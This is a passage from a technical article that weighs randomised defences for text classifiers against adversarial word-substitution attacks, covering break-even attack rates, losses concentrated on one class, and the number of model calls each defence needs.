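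Randomly deleting a small share of the words raised accuracy on IMDB by about one point. With 25,000 test reviews, this gain is too large to be due to chance in which reviews were chosen. It could come from training the classifier on texts with missing words, or from deciding each answer by a vote over 1,000 copies. However, the average certified radius at that deletion rate was only 0.34 words.

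Masking words may work better than deleting them when texts are short. On AG's News, RanMASK had a clean accuracy of 93.9% with 80% of the words masked, and CERT-ED had 93.3% with 80% deleted. CERT-ED did better on the four datasets with longer texts. Huang and colleagues suggest that the length of a short text carries information, and masking preserves that length.

### When the protection outweighs the loss

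Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary texts by $L$ points and raises it on attacked texts by $G$ points. If attackers have altered a share $s$ of all incoming texts, overall accuracy changes by

$$sG - (1-s)L$$

This is positive only if

$$s > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Both numbers come from the experiment with four random changes on SST-2, and $G$ is averaged over the four attacks. The table applies the rule to the figures Wang and colleagues measured when the attacks queried the randomised system. For the last column, BERT was also trained on randomly changed sentences.

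| Random change | Loss on ordinary texts, $L$ | Gain under attack, $G$ | Attacked share needed | Share needed after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 2.1 | 37.0 | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Adverbs | 3.1 | 32.9 | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Language-model suggestions | 6.4 | 32.5 | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| Back-translation | 1.1 | 8.9 | 11.0% | 5.8% |

Replacing words with random synonyms raises overall accuracy once attackers have altered more than about one text in 19. For language-model suggestions, the threshold is about one in six. Back-translation reduces accuracy on ordinary sentences the least, but it protects so little against attacks that its threshold is twice as high as that for synonyms.

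If only one text in 100 is attacked, random synonyms add 0.37 points to overall accuracy through the attacked texts and subtract 2.08 through the others, a net loss of 1.7 points. A defence can therefore achieve high accuracy under attack and still make a classifier less accurate in daily use.

Under this rule, the share of texts that attackers must alter for a defence to break even also depends on the task. Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED against the TextFooler attack. On IMDB, they measured a loss of 6.9 points and a gain of 46.0, so the defence would break even if attackers altered 13% of the reviews. On spam emails, the loss was 0.4 points and the gain 59.3, so the share would be only 0.7%.

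### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts every mistake equally. A moderator may consider it worse to let a threat through than to hold back a harmless joke, while a company that measures customer opinion may care most about ordinary reviews. If an error on an ordinary text does $w$ times as much harm as an error on an attacked one, the condition becomes

$$s > \frac{wL}{wL+G}$$

For random synonyms without extra training, the share falls from 5.4% to 1.1% if an error on an attacked text is five times as harmful as one on an ordinary text, and rises to 22% if the reverse is true.

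The gain $G$ also depends on the attack. Against BERT-Attack, random synonyms gained 56.7 points, so attacks need to make up 3.6% of inputs to justify the loss. Against SCPN, which paraphrases whole sentences, they gained 9.0 points, and the share needed rises to 19%. If attackers mostly use a language model to rewrite text fluently, $G$ may be close to zero, in which case the loss would be justified only if nearly all inputs were attacks.

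Finally, the rule treats the attacked share as fixed and the attacked texts as a random selection. In practice, attackers may give up when a defence works or try harder when it does not, and on a social platform they mainly disguise texts that would otherwise be removed. A platform would do better to estimate $L$ and $G$ from its own posts than to use values measured on film reviews.

### Reducing the loss on ordinary texts

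Training on randomly changed texts helps the classifier recognise an opinion in unusual wording. With random synonyms, it cut the accuracy loss on SST-2 to 0.8 points, but with language-model suggestions the loss was still 4.6 points. Training may have helped less there because the language model can turn "good" into "bad" while the sentence keeps its old label, so the classifier learns from a wrong example.

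The share in the table should not be the only basis for choosing a defence, as the results for random adverbs show. Training lowered the share needed and raised accuracy on ordinary sentences by 2.0 points, but it lowered accuracy under attack by 11.8 points. The trained version is therefore the better choice only if attackers alter less than about 14% of the texts.

Changing only suspicious texts reduces the loss in accuracy further. On SST-2, the framework with an anomaly detector lost 0.2 points on ordinary sentences and gained 35.3 under attack, so the gain would outweigh the loss if at least 0.6% of texts were attacked. With one text in 100 attacked, it would raise overall accuracy by about 0.2 points, whereas substituting random synonyms in every text would lower it by 0.4, even with extra training. These estimates are rough, since 0.2 points on this test set is only about four sentences.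 They also assume that attackers do not try to get past the detector.

AdvFooler adds noise inside the model instead of changing words. Hoang and colleagues compared how much the classifier's error on individual news items varied under AdvFooler and under SAFER and RanMASK, which both change words. The error varied least under AdvFooler.

On AG's News, the published accuracy loss for AdvFooler with BERT is 0.5 points, but the accuracies in the same table give a loss of 1.5 points, more than the one-point drop the noise was supposed to cause. Against TextFooler on AG's News, the share needed is 10% for AdvFooler and 7% for SAFER, which gained less but also lost less.

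### Losses that fall on one class

Average accuracy can hide a large loss on one label. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) showed this for image classifiers that vote over many noisy copies of each image. In one such classifier, accuracy on pictures of cats fell from 67% to 22% when the noise level rose from 0.12 to 1.00. The most accurate class was automobiles at the lower noise level, with 92%, and ships at the higher level, with 68%.

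The cause is geometric, since wide noise can push most copies of an input out of the region that has the correct label. Suppose a classifier assigns label A to numbers between −1 and 1 and label B to all others. The defence adds normally distributed noise to copies of the input and takes a majority vote on their labels. With a standard deviation of 1, a copy of the number 0 stays inside the interval 68% of the time, so the vote gives A. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it stays inside only 49.5% of the time, so the vote gives B even at the centre of the interval, and no input is labelled A. Using more copies makes the vote more likely to give this wrong answer.

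Training on noisy pictures reduced the difference in accuracy between classes but did not remove it. At a noise level of 0.5, a classifier trained only on clean pictures had an accuracy of 0% on more than three quarters of the ten classes. After training with noise, the worst class averaged 42% and the best 82%. Mohapatra and colleagues explain that this training minimises errors on single noisy copies, which can conflict with making the vote accurate, and the finished system depends on the vote.

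These results come from images with normally distributed noise and do not transfer directly to text, but random deletion may well have a similar effect on abusive posts. Deleting the only insult makes an abusive post look harmless, while deleting words from a harmless post seldom makes it look abusive. If 5% of posts are abusive and the defence causes the classifier to miss half of them, overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 percentage points. This would be a modest loss under the break-even rule, even though the filter exists to catch those posts. Similarly, a classifier with a "neutral" label would probably assign it more often to copies that have lost their opinion words.

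The loss may also differ between groups of users. A synonym table built from standard English has few entries for slang, and a spelling corrector may replace dialect words with unrelated standard ones. Accuracy can fall further for people who write short posts than for people who write long ones. In languages such as Turkish, where a suffix can negate a verb, deleting one word removes both the verb and the negation, so the typical errors would also be different. The size of these differences can't be determined from the text experiments above, which used English reviews, news and emails and measured accuracy for all classes together. A platform could measure them by comparing clean accuracy with the defence on and off, separately for each label, language and range of text length.

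### Calls to the model

Voting multiplies the computation needed. The table compares how many times each method runs a model on one text, using the settings from the main experiments. The last column shows how much text the models process, as a multiple of the original text's length, for a review of ten equally long sentences.

| Method | Model calls | Text read |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, or AdvFooler's noise inside the model | 1 | 1 |
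| One random synonym change | 1 | 1 |
| Detector, then synonyms if suspicious | 2 | 2 |
| LRSM, random words | 9 | 9 |
| RS&V, random synonyms | 26 | 26 |
| Increased Randomness Defense | 41 | about 4 |
| Random Perturbations Defense | 70 | about 7 |
| CERT-ED at 90% deletion, label only | 1,000 | 100 |
| CERT-ED at 90% deletion, label and certified radius | 5,000 | 500 |

The table leaves out the spelling corrector that ran before each random synonym change. Back-translation would also need two runs of a translation program.

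Hoang and colleagues timed BERT on the IMDB test set. It took 75 seconds without a defence and 77 seconds with AdvFooler. It took 1,752 seconds with RanMASK and 1,772 with SAFER, both more than 23 times as long as without a defence.

Certification takes much longer. On one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, Huang and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds per IMDB review with AdaptDel, 3.3 with CERT-ED and 13.3 with RanMASK. A platform that received a million such reviews a day would need about 34 A100s running continuously for AdaptDel, or about 154 for RanMASK. If it needed only the label and not the radius, a fifth as many would probably be enough, since classifying the copies takes nearly all the time. Social media posts are shorter and would take less time.

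Deletion also makes training faster because it produces shorter copies. Training on IMDB took about 2.2 hours without a defence, 2.3 with CERT-ED and 1.2 with AdaptDel, compared with 5.7 for RanMASK. AdaptDel+ also needs a one-time search over text lengths, which takes another 12 hours.

The number of calls matters more when the classifier is a large language model, because the operator pays for each call and sends the instructions again with every copy. If one call costs a hundredth of a cent, classifying a million posts a day costs $100 without a defence, $2,600 with 26 calls per post and $500,000 with 5,000. The operator can classify the copies at the same time, so users need not wait much longer, but the bill stays the same. Wang and colleagues name repeated sampling as one of the two main limitations of earlier certification methods for language models.

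A platform can avoid some of these calls. In a majority vote over 25 copies, it can stop as soon as one label has 13 votes, because the remaining copies cannot change the result. When all copies agree, this saves 12 of the 25 calls. The platform could also run a small detector on every post, take the vote only for flagged posts, and classify the rest with a single call. If the detector flagged 5% of posts, each post would need an average of 2.2 calls to the language model instead of 25, plus one call to the detector.
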